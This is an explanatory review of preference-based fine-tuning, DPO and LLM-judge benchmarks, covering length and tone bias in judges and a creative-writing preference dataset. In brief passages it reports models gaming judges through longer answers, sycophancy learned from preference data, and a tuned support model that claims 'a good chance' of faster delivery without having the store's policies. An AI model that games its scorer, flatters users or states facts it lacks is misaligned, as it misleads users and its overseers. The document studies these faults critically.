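# Preference-based fine-tuning of language models: datasets, benchmarks and transfer across tasks

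## What preference training is, and what it means for a gain to transfer

Preference-based fine-tuning adjusts a language model after its main training on large amounts of text. It uses a collection of judgements that one answer to a prompt is better than another. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the better ones and less likely to produce answers like the worse ones. The method helped turn text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers often use it for qualities that can't be checked against an answer key, such as tone, warmth and writing style.

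Preference training changes the whole model. A developer who wants a warmer assistant cannot change only its warmth, because the model uses the same parameters to do arithmetic, recall facts and write code. Training that improves one quality may improve, worsen or have no effect on performance on tasks outside the training data, and the only way to find out is to test the model on those tasks.

### Why people compare answers

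Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One tells the user to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other opens with sympathy, then suggests a single practice run and some rest. The advice is much the same and neither reply contains an error, so grading for correctness would pass both. It would not separate Lambert's other example either, a pair of short poems about an optimistic goldfish from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. A reader may prefer one poem, but can't look up which is right the way they could look up the name of a president.

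The obvious alternative to preference training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers from good writers. Developers use SFT too, usually as a first step. But a warm, well-judged reply takes skill to write, while almost anyone can read two replies and pick one. Lambert counts this among the main reasons preference data works so well, and thinks the same is true of AI models, which now do much of the labelling. Unlike a single example answer, a comparison also includes a sample of what to avoid.

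Each example in the data is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two answers, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The labels record only which answer the judge liked better, not whether either is correct, so both answers may be right or both wrong.

OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), a guide for developers, recommends direct preference optimisation (DPO) for subjective preferences such as tone and politeness, but not for teaching a wholly new task. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a separate scoring model. In the guide's example, a fictional company called Good Vibes Corp wants its support assistant to sound upbeat. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, expanded ten seed questions about orders and refunds into 500. It then answered each question twice, first with instructions to be "outrageously friendly" and then with instructions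 to be terse and show no empathy. The example used 400 of the resulting pairs for training and 50 for the final test. A larger model graded the enthusiasm of the replies from 0 to 4, and the average rose by 0.45 after training, from 2.525 to just under 3.

That is a real gain on a very narrow test. The script does not shuffle the questions before it splits them, so 49 of the 50 test questions come from a single seed question about faster shipping. OpenAI measured only tone, and only on customer-service questions.

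OpenAI's current documentation, *Direct preference optimization*, also recommends the method for tone and style, among other uses, but carries a notice that the fine-tuning service is closing. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations new to fine-tuning lost access in May 2026, and the remaining customers can start no new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Google offers the same kind of training for its own models, and Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes a similar purpose, which is to capture subjective preferences that are hard to pin down with specific labels.

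### From pairs to scores

A single pair records only which answer won. To learn something general from thousands of them, most methods assume that every answer has a hidden score, and that the answer with the higher score usually wins, but not always. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, makes the assumption exact:

P(A beats B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

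The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between scores. Adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 7 is meaningful only relative to other scores.

A reward model estimates these scores. It is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer instead of predicting the next word. Its training loss for a pair is −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected), which is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one and large when the rejected answer scores higher.

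*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning. They then ranked between four and nine model outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs. In a separate check, reward models were right 72.4% of the time when predicting the preferences of labellers they had learned from, and 69.6% of the time for other labellers. The labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so a reward model predicted a labeller's preferences roughly as well as another labeller would have, and it is hard to see how it could do much better.

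### Training against the scores

Once there is a reward model, training can continue without people. The language model answers a new prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For years the standard algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It clips its updates so that no single one changes the model much (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*).

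The quantity that PPO maximises is the score minus a penalty:

score − β × log( p(answer) / q(answer) )

Here p is the probability of the answer under the model in training, and q is its probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this training began. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference model. The penalty matters because the reward model was trained on answers like those the starting model writes. Its scores are unreliable for very different answers, and an optimiser will find ones that score highly but have little merit. The penalty also keeps the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring phrases.

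Best-of-n sampling uses the same reward model but doesn't train the language model on its scores. The language model writes n answers to each query, and the user sees only the one the reward model scores highest. This is simple to set up, but generating n answers for every query takes a lot of compute. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) compared their own method with best-of-n sampling, whose benefit levelled off at 128 answers per query in their dialogue test.

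### DPO, with one pair worked through

The method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed removes both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. They started from a known result: for any given scores, the model that best trades score against penalty has the form

p(answer) = q(answer) × e^(score/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing Z would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless. But one can turn the equation round and express the score through the probabilities:

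score = β × log( p(answer) / q(answer) ) + β × log Z

Z depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. So Z cancels. What remains are probabilities that the two models can compute directly, and the loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( p(chosen)/q(chosen) ) − log( p(rejected)/q(rejected) ) ] )

Suppose β is 0.1. After some training, the log-ratio for the chosen answer is +2, so the model now gives it about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does. The log-ratio for the rejected answer is −3, so the model gives it about a twentieth of the reference probability. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. The modelled probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer is σ(0.5), or about 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47. Before training, both log-ratios were zero, the probability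 was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69, so the model now fits this preference better, though the loss can still fall further.

In the same example, a β of 1 would give a margin of 5 and a loss of about 0.007, which training could reduce almost no further. With a high β, the model therefore stops changing early and stays close to where it began, while a low β lets it move further. OpenAI suggests starting with a β of around 1 for most purposes, and used an aggressive setting of 0.1 for Good Vibes Corp.

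The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. If they were −1 and −6, the margin would still be 0.5 and the loss would still be 0.47, although the chosen answer would have become less probable than before. According to Lambert, the probabilities of both answers often fall in practice, with the rejected one falling further. The lost probability must move to other text, which may appear in neither column of the dataset. How much this matters is still unclear, but it is one way a model can change in respects that nobody labelled.

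In the original experiments, DPO did at least as well as PPO, and its simplicity made it popular with groups that could not run full reinforcement learning. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning did slightly better in later comparisons. Researchers have also published many methods related to these two, including KTO, ORPO and GRPO. Lambert thinks the choice among DPO's variants matters far less than the starting model and the data.

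### The loss rewards whatever separates the answers

The DPO loss uses only two probabilities for each answer, one from the model being trained and one from the reference model. It doesn't include the judge's reason for preferring one answer. If the chosen answers tend to differ from the rejected ones in some feature, such as tone, the loss falls when the model adopts that feature, whether or not anyone intended it.

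In the first training pair for Good Vibes Corp, both replies ask the customer for an order number, but the friendly one has 48 words and four emoji, while the blunt one has seven words and no emoji. A model could lower its loss on pairs like this by learning to be warm, to write longer replies or to use emoji. The test could not show which of these it had learned, because the grader was told to count a single emoji or exclamation mark as a sign of enthusiasm.

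In a sample pair from OpenAI's documentation, the user asks how cold San Francisco is today. The preferred answer gives a high of 68°F and a low of 57°F, while the other says only that it is not particularly cold. The sample's tool list is empty, so the model cannot look up the weather. Enough pairs like this could teach a model to state precise figures whether or not it has them.

Careful construction helps, but the chosen and rejected responses can still differ in unintended ways. To teach a model to obey constraints, Lambert describes requesting a poem about goldfish in which every sentence begins with the letter g, then requesting one without that constraint, and using the first as the chosen response and the second as the rejected one. The two poems should differ only in whether they follow the constraint, but in Lambert's example the unconstrained poem was also the worse poem.

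Human judges tend to favour longer answers and answers that agree with them. The preference for agreement can produce sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. Labelling instructions rarely mention this preference, so it can pass from the judges through the data into the model without anyone having asked for it.

For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, developers deliberately took the chosen answers from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected answers from one about a fiftieth of that size. According to Lambert, the reasoning is that a model learns more from the difference between the two answers than from the exact source of either. If that is right, the useful question about any preference dataset is what its chosen answers have in common that its rejected answers lack.

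### Four things a gain might carry over to

"It generalises" can mean four things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT for all four, so it is a convenient example.

The mildest test of transfer uses new prompts of the same kind as the training prompts. The main InstructGPT results come from prompts by customers who had no prompts in the training data. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers by a wide margin to those of GPT-3, the model it started from. Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred its answers at about the same rate. The Good Vibes Corp result also comes from a test of this kind.

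In transfer to a new domain, the task stays the same but the material changes. More than 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English and little of it was code, yet the model could summarise code, answer questions about it and sometimes follow instructions in other languages. Ouyang and colleagues report this qualitatively, without scores. Rafailov and colleagues ran a firmer test, in which models trained to summarise Reddit posts had to summarise news articles.

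InstructGPT's gains did not transfer to some other skills. After preference training by PPO, it did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an "alignment tax". They greatly reduced it by mixing some of the original pretraining into the preference training, and labellers liked the resulting model about as well. The loss therefore depended partly on how the model was trained, not just on the aim of pleasing labellers.

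The last possibility is that a gain transfers to a different quality of the answers, such as honesty. InstructGPT improved on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, but the size of the improvement is less certain. The paper's introduction reports truthful and informative answers about twice as often as from GPT-3, while the results section describes the improvement as small but significant, and the smallest model got slightly worse. The improvement is also not clear evidence of transfer, because the labellers were instructed to consider truthfulness when they ranked answers, unlike people who label pairs for warmth.

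The sample output from Good Vibes Corp shows how a model's tone can improve while its honesty gets worse. When a customer asked for faster delivery, the untrained model replied that it depends on the store's policies. The trained model's reply was friendlier and said there was "a good chance", though neither model had been given the policies. A grader that scored only enthusiasm would have missed this problem, but one example proves nothing about the model as a whole.

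### How to measure it

Most results for tone and style are win rates. A win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer to a fixed alternative, so 50% means the two are level. The judge may be a person or an LLM judge, which is a language model that does the comparing and has its own biases. The choice of alternative matters as much as the choice of judge. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but in 71% when Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt with a few worked examples.

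The usual measure of transfer across domains is the generalisation gap, which is the score on the source domain, where the preference data came from, minus the score on the target domain, where the model is tested. In the experiment by Rafailov and colleagues, with GPT-4 as judge, the DPO model's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time on Reddit posts and 36% of the time on news articles, a gap of 25 points. For PPO the figures were 57% and 26%, a gap of 31 points.

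The 25-point gap does not measure how much the model failed to transfer, because the opponent changed along with the domain, and the reference summaries of news articles may be harder to beat. The comparison ranks DPO above PPO on news, but without a row for the model before preference training, we can't tell how much of the 36% came from the preference pairs and how much the model could do already. A small gap is also not a good result in itself, since a model that is equally bad in both domains has a gap of zero.

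The gap is no use at all for a different skill or a different quality, because nobody can subtract a mathematics score from a warmth score. There the sensible comparison is between the same model before and after training, on a ground-truth benchmark, which is a test whose answers one can check against a key or by running code. Five of them recur in this field:

- MMLU asks multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law.
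- GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics problems in words, each with a single number as its answer.
- TruthfulQA asks questions to which a popular misconception supplies a tempting wrong answer; the multiple-choice version has a key, while free-form answers need a grader.
- IFEval gives instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count.
- HumanEval asks for short Python functions, which then pass or fail a set of automatic tests.

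## Chat benchmarks scored by language models, compared with tests that have right answers

Since 2023, researchers have relied on chat benchmarks to score answers that can't be checked against an answer key. These benchmarks combine a fixed set of open-ended prompts with an LLM judge. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) reviewed nine preference-optimisation methods and found that four of the papers on them used only LLM judges in their main text.

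A model's higher score on a chat benchmark means that the judge model rated its answers higher, not necessarily that it knows more or behaves more safely. Feuer and colleagues ran the first large test of whether models with higher scores are also more knowledgeable or safer.

### How verdicts become a score

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced two ways to measure how much people like a chatbot's answers. MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, from roleplay to mathematics, each with a follow-up. In one, the chatbot has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 marks each of the 160 answers out of ten, and the average is the score. In Chatbot Arena, a visitor to the website types any question, reads answers from two anonymous chatbots and votes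 for one. The Bradley-Terry model then turns the votes into a score for each chatbot.

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions and compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, outputs the probability that the new model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard from 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. They grouped the prompts by topic, had GPT-4 Turbo rate them for qualities such as specificity and domain knowledge, and sampled 500 from the highly rated topics. This favours technical problems. Game development and mathematical proofs rated highly, while "Flirty Texting Strategies" rated poorly, so Arena-Hard contains few of the prompts for which tone matters most. For each prompt, the judge writes its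 own answer, compares the model's answer with one from an early GPT-4, and gives a verdict on a five-point scale. It does this twice, swapping the order of the answers. A Bradley-Terry model converts the 1,000 verdicts into a win rate. The evaluation costs about $20 per model.

The order of the answers is swapped because judges favour certain positions. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two very similar answers in both orders, its verdicts were consistent only 65% of the time, and an early Claude model's were consistent 24% of the time. Judges also favour longer answers. The same researchers padded 23 answers by restating a list each already contained. GPT-3.5 and Claude rated the padded version as better in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%.

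GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the MT-Bench comparisons in which neither declared a tie, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. This result did much to persuade researchers to accept LLM judges. But agreement fell as the two models got closer in performance, to about 70% for the closest pairs. The versions of a model before and after light preference training may well be that close.

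### Correcting for length and style

GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% on AlpacaEval against itself by construction. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) raised the same model's score to 64.3% by telling it to answer in as much detail as possible, and lowered it to 22.9% by telling it to be concise.

Their remedy is a regression that estimates how much of each verdict comes from length. It has the form

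P(model wins) = σ( model term + length term + question term )

where σ is the same function as in Bradley-Terry. The model term reflects how good the model is relative to the opponent. The length term grows with the difference in length between the two answers and then levels off, since a tenth extra paragraph impresses a judge less than the first. The question term allows for the fact that the opponent finds some questions harder than others. After fitting the regression to the judge's verdicts, Dubois and colleagues delete the length term and recompute the win rate, which estimates the result if both answers had been equally long. Suppose that on some question the model and question terms add up to −0.4 and the length term is +0.8. The model's chance of winning is σ(0.4), or 60%. Without the length term it is σ(−0.4), or 40%.

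With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo scores 41.9% when concise, 50% by default and 51.6% when detailed. A GPT-4 version from June 2023, whose answers were little more than half as long as the opponent's, rises from 15.8% to 30.2%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena improves from 0.94 to 0.98. Open models trained with RLHF fell furthest in the ranking. Dubois and colleagues think this fits the hypothesis that such models had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers. If so, part of the reported gain from preference training came from longer answers.

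Correcting win rates for length does not fully remove its effect. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a model whose length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% as its developers varied the length they asked for.

Human voters have similar preferences. In August 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added length, headers, bold text and lists to the regression behind the public leaderboard. Length had by far the largest effect. With these controls, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most frontier models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. They note that their analysis is observational. An answer that reasons step by step is longer and may also be more correct, and the regression can't measure how much of its advantage is legitimate.

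Li and colleagues applied the same style control to Arena-Hard, with mixed results. Asking Llama-3.1-70B for more detail raised its uncorrected score from 44.5 to 53.5, but with style control the detailed version scored 39.8, below the default's 41.7. Asking for more markdown formatting hardly changed the uncorrected score but lowered the style-controlled score from 41.7 to 34.9. Either the formatting made the answers worse in a way that the uncorrected score didn't reflect, or style control overcorrects.

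None of these controls covers tone. Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, added controls for emoji counts and tone in 2025. It used Gemini 2.0 Flash to label the tone of each chatbot's answers in a conversation, on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes and negative ones in 78%. Neutral answers lost to every tone except mildly negative. They lost narrowly even to very negative answers, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. With the new controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

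That Llama entry, which differed from the version Meta released to the public, had already caused a dispute. In an April 2025 statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Other leaderboards now make corrections too. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), for example, describes controls for length, formatting and loading time.

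However, a developer who trains a model for warmth can't treat the corrected score as the true one, because controlling for tone subtracts the intended gain along with any unintended ones. It makes more sense to report both scores and compare them.

### Do judge scores track anything else?

Zheng and colleagues found an early hint that scores on MT-Bench, which a language model grades, and MMLU, which has right answers, might not rise together. They used SFT to train LLaMA-7B, a small open model, on about 3,000 good conversations. Its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95, but its MMLU score rose only from 35.2% to 37.3%. When they trained on a dataset with about 77 times as much text, MMLU reached 47.1%, while MT-Bench reached only 6.00. The small dataset was therefore enough for almost all of the gain on MT-Bench, but for less than a fifth of the gain on MMLU. Zheng and colleagues concluded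 that developers should use both kinds of test.

Feuer and colleagues first correlated eight leading models' scores on Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena with their scores on two large collections of ground-truth tests, LiveBench and Stanford's HELM.

| Pair of benchmarks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
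| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

These numbers don't support the claim in the abstract of *Style Outweighs Substance* that judge preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures. With only eight models, a standard 95% interval around the correlation of 0.51 runs from about −0.3 to 0.9, which includes both zero and 0.81. All eight were also top performers, and correlations shrink when models are close in quality. Human votes on Chatbot Arena are also only moderately correlated with the ground-truth tests, so the gap isn't unique to machine judges.

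The main study is better evidence. Feuer and colleagues combined 19 existing benchmarks into SOS-Bench (Substance Outweighs Style Benchmark), which has 152,380 test items, all with right answers, divided into world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They then ran it on many differently fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta.

The three parts differ greatly in size. About 85% of the items concern safety, and 58,500 of them come from a single test of social bias. Instruction following has only 740 items, which makes its scores imprecise. The part labelled "world knowledge" also includes mathematics, coding and reasoning.

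### What rudeness, brevity and error cost

To find out what affects the judge's scores, Feuer and colleagues made four altered versions of the answers from the model with the best Arena-Hard score. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the answers to be sarcastic in one version, very concise in another and repetitive in vocabulary in a third, with instructions not to change the content. For the fourth, the researchers changed one important fact in each answer by hand. A judge then scored every version.

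| Change to the answers | Loss of judge score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary | 8% |
| One factual error | 13% |
| Very concise | 63% |
| Sarcastic | 96% |

A model with a score of 40 would drop to about 35 if every answer contained an error, and to below 2 if its tone were sarcastic. Feuer and colleagues take this as evidence of implicit bias, meaning that the judge prioritizes some criteria over others without instructions to do so.

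The sarcasm result doesn't quite support that reading. The experiment replaced Arena-Hard's usual judging instructions with five criteria, and the one for style asks for a tone that is "conversational and friendly", so a judge that penalizes sarcasm is following its instructions. The edits also differ enormously in size. In the published example, a user wants to build a chatbot that answers questions from CSV and PDF files. The factual error is one line, far down a long answer, that recommends formatting the data inconsistently. The sarcastic version is jeering in nearly every sentence, because the prompt told GPT-4o-mini to annoy the reader. Most people would probably mind the jeering more than the bad line, which they might not notice.

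The judge may not have noticed the error either. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests judges on pairs in which one answer is correct and the other is not. It found that GPT-4o with Arena-Hard's judging prompt picked the correct answer about 57% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Zheng and colleagues had seen the same weakness in mathematics. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, even on problems it could solve by itself, and in 3 of 20 when given a reference solution. The 13% therefore depends on both how often the judge catches a mistake and how heavily it penalizes the mistakes it catches. Newer judges are much stronger and surely catch more, but how they weigh an error against a pleasant manner is harder to guess. People can have the same problem. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave deliberately flawed answers to crowd workers, experts and language models, and reported a worrying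 bias in the ratings of answers with factual errors.

Making answers more concise cut their score by almost two thirds. This is the most awkward result for the benchmark, because its instructions list conciseness as a virtue and tell the judge not to favour longer responses. Some of the loss may be fair, since the rewriting prompt also removed helpful tips and comments in code.

These results show that an LLM judge reacts to tone, so it can confirm that training made a model friendlier. But a general-purpose judge applies a fixed standard of politeness, so a dataset that taught a model to be terse or acerbic would lower its score even if the training worked perfectly. Judges also have trouble with creative writing, where both answers may be right. A rising win rate is weak evidence that the model stayed accurate, because the score still goes up if a friendlier tone adds more than 13% and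 each answer contains one new error.

### Style, or a general impression?

Feuer and colleagues also had the judge rate each answer on the five criteria before giving an overall verdict. Averaged over four judge models, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with the style score, 0.96 with completeness, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness. They conclude that judges weight style above the other criteria.

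A halo effect would produce much the same figures. Human raters who form a good general impression of someone tend to rate that person highly on every trait, and a judge that produces all its ratings in one reply could do the same. The overall impression would then determine the style score, rather than the reverse. The paper's factor analysis, which identifies ratings that rise and fall together, gives some support to this explanation. Across 12,000 judgements by GPT-4o, correctness, completeness and style were almost equally related to one common factor, with loadings of 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81. This suggests that the judge hardly separated style from correctness.

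Later work has drawn more attention to this problem. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, cites a 2025 study by Feuer and others, which found that ratings on supposedly distinct criteria merge ("factor collapse") and that the stated criteria explain verdicts poorly. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a broader critique of research on LLM judges, argues that researchers have often checked whether verdicts look plausible, match human ones and stay the same when repeated, but have paid little attention to whether a judge measures the quality it is supposed to. A judge with a strong halo could pass all three checks.

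If a language model scores a reply for accuracy and for a quality such as warmth or empathy in the same prompt, a high score for that quality may raise the accuracy score even if the reply is no more accurate. Scoring each quality in a separate prompt should help, and testing accuracy against known right answers avoids the problem.

### What each stage of training changed

The second half of *Style Outweighs Substance* measures the same models after SFT and again after preference optimisation. This is more relevant to transfer than the better-known sarcasm experiment.

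In the SFT stage, larger and more varied datasets improved results on all three parts of SOS-Bench, most of all on instruction following. Narrow datasets did badly even on their own subject. A model trained on 2.8 million mostly coding examples scored 5.3 on coding, while one trained on a general mixture of 4 million scored 18.6. Arena-Hard scores, however, did not correlate with dataset size.

In the second stage, Feuer and colleagues trained three of the SFT models with DPO, each on about 60,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose preference dataset. The table gives scores before and after DPO.

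| SFT dataset | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

Arena-Hard scores rose by half in one case and more than doubled in the others. World knowledge scores fell every time, by one to two points, with a margin of error of half a point. The changes in instruction following could be noise, since all are within their margins of error of about 3.5 points. Safety improved clearly for Magpie and very little for Tulu. The paper's safety results for UltraChat are inconsistent, because safety after DPO is 46.8 in another table, which would be a loss.

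Before DPO, the Tulu model beat the Magpie model on all three ground-truth measures, by seven points on instruction following and safety. But on Arena-Hard, the Magpie model scored 18.0 and the Tulu model 4.3. A developer who had only the Arena-Hard scores would have picked the model that was worse on all three ground-truth measures. Feuer and colleagues describe the Magpie model's style as verbose, didactic and blandly polite. Its reply to the question about CSV and PDF files, for example, begins "What a fantastic idea!"

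It is less clear how strong the evidence is for the loss of knowledge. The margins of error account for the choice of test questions but not for random variation between training runs. When the researchers compared their models with other groups' models trained on the same SFT data, average LiveBench scores differed by one to four points. Still, the loss appeared in all three DPO runs and with three of the four other methods they tried on the UltraChat model. The exception, ORPO, did not reduce knowledge but lowered the safety score by almost five points.

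All the DPO runs used one preference dataset and models with 8 billion parameters. Feuer and colleagues cite earlier work in which only small models lost ability, but they did not test larger ones. The drop resembles the "alignment tax" of InstructGPT, which its developers reduced by mixing in pretraining data, so a change in training might reduce this drop too.

The Arena-Hard gains can also be read more charitably, because readers value a well-organised explanation and a multiple-choice test gives no credit for it. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, scored 47% on MMLU but was close to useless in conversation. The judge's score measures something that people value, but it would be a mistake to assume that it also measures knowledge and safety.

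### Predicting preferences from questions with answers

If average scores on ground-truth tests correlate poorly with preferences, part of the reason may be that averaging gives every question equal weight. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchAlign, a method that weights each question by how informative it is about preference. It learns the weights from a table of which models answered which questions correctly and a ranking of the same models by preference. A model's new score is the weighted sum of its results. Training uses the same loss as for a reward model, but compares whole models instead of single answers.

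The data came from a public leaderboard of 4,576 models, 4,364 of them with complete results, and from 21,065 questions in five benchmarks. Gutierrez and colleagues learned the weights from smaller models and tested them on models with more than 70 billion parameters. Replacing plain averages with learned weights raised the rank correlation with a helpfulness ranking from 0.15 to 0.71, and the share of model pairs ordered correctly from 54% to 78%. For honesty, the correlation rose from 0.20 to 0.71. Using only the most predictive of 52 tasks gave a correlation of 0.49 for helpfulness, so much of the improvement came from leaving out irrelevant questions.

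So tests with right answers hold more information about preferences than their averages suggest. But reward models, not people, produced the target rankings by scoring answers to IFEval prompts. BenchAlign therefore learned to predict the rankings of particular reward models, whose reliability is a separate problem. With a different reward model for helpfulness, the correlation reached only 0.33. The method works best where the benchmark and the preference have something in common.

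It also needs a lot of data, about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions when nobody knows in advance which are informative. Existing techniques for removing redundant questions reduce the number of questions to 1,500 with little loss. As few as 20 models could be enough, but the researchers identified such small sets of models only after seeing the results and failed to find a rule for choosing them beforehand. A developer must also already have a trustworthy preference ranking, which, as Gutierrez and colleagues admit, makes it less obvious that a new benchmark is needed.

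The weights can be misleading if read as a measure of quality. The loss allows negative weights, so a question could count against the models that answer it correctly if the reward model gives those models low scores. A correlation across thousands of different models is also weak evidence of how any one of them changes during training. Models that are good at mathematics may also tend to be pleasant to talk to, because large and careful developers work on both, even if training any one of them to be more pleasant makes its mathematics worse.

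## Creative writing: pairs in which both answers are correct

If one of two stories in a creative-writing preference pair has broken grammar or ignores the prompt, a reward model can pick the other without learning anything about style. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this shortcut with WritingPreferenceBench, a dataset of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in which both answers are supposed to be correct and similar in length. The dataset comes from ByteDance Seed, an AI research group at TikTok's parent company, and M-A-P, an open-source research community.

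### Filtering out the errors

Two creative-writing instructors drafted outlines for 51 categories of writing, from poems and martial-arts fiction to slogans, cover letters and meeting minutes. Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the outlines into full prompts, which the instructors checked. One prompt asks for a poem about a grandmother's old refrigerator that no longer cools and is now used as a cupboard. Twenty models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, wrote five answers to each prompt. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the answers for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt.

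Eleven trained annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the remaining answers from 0 to 3. A 3 means creative and good enough to publish, a 2 competent but predictable, a 1 formulaic, and a 0 fundamentally flawed or off-topic. Two answers became a pair if at least two of three annotators preferred the same one, their scores differed by at least one point, and their lengths did not differ greatly. If three annotators each pick a side, at least two must agree, so the agreement rule can only exclude pairs that some annotators scored as equal, and most of the selection comes from the score gap.

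The remaining differences are probably not all a matter of taste. The annotation guidelines also covered grammar, the constraints in the prompt and, for non-fiction, factual accuracy. An answer could score 1 for awkward word choice or even for being in the wrong language. In Chinese, the median chosen answer scored 3 and the median rejected answer scored 1, which the guidelines compare to a middle-school essay. Many Chinese pairs therefore differ in basic competence. The English pairs, with medians of 3 and 2, are closer to what the researchers intended.

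Chosen English answers are also longer, averaging 1,450 words against 840 for rejected ones, with medians of about 960 and 790. Their lengths vary more too, with a standard deviation of 1,802 words against 593. Ying and colleagues explain this by saying that good writing comes in many lengths, while mediocre writing follows a formula. They may be right, but the annotators may also have liked longer pieces, or the better models may write more. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of a rule that always picks the longer answer, which would help to settle this. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses 263 of the pairs and repeats the claim that the dataset controls for length.

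### One very good score

Ying and colleagues tested ordinary "scalar" reward models, which output a single number, and reasoning reward models, which write an assessment of both answers before choosing a winner. The four scalar models agreed with the annotators on 52.7% of pairs on average, where guessing gives 50%. Fourteen language models used as judges without training for the task averaged 53.9%. The best reasoning reward model reached 81.8% in English. The paper concludes that current methods mostly learn to detect errors, and that judging subjective quality may require explicit reasoning.

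| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | scalar | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | scalar | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | scalar | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | reasoning | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | reasoning | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | reasoning | 81.8 | 73.3 |

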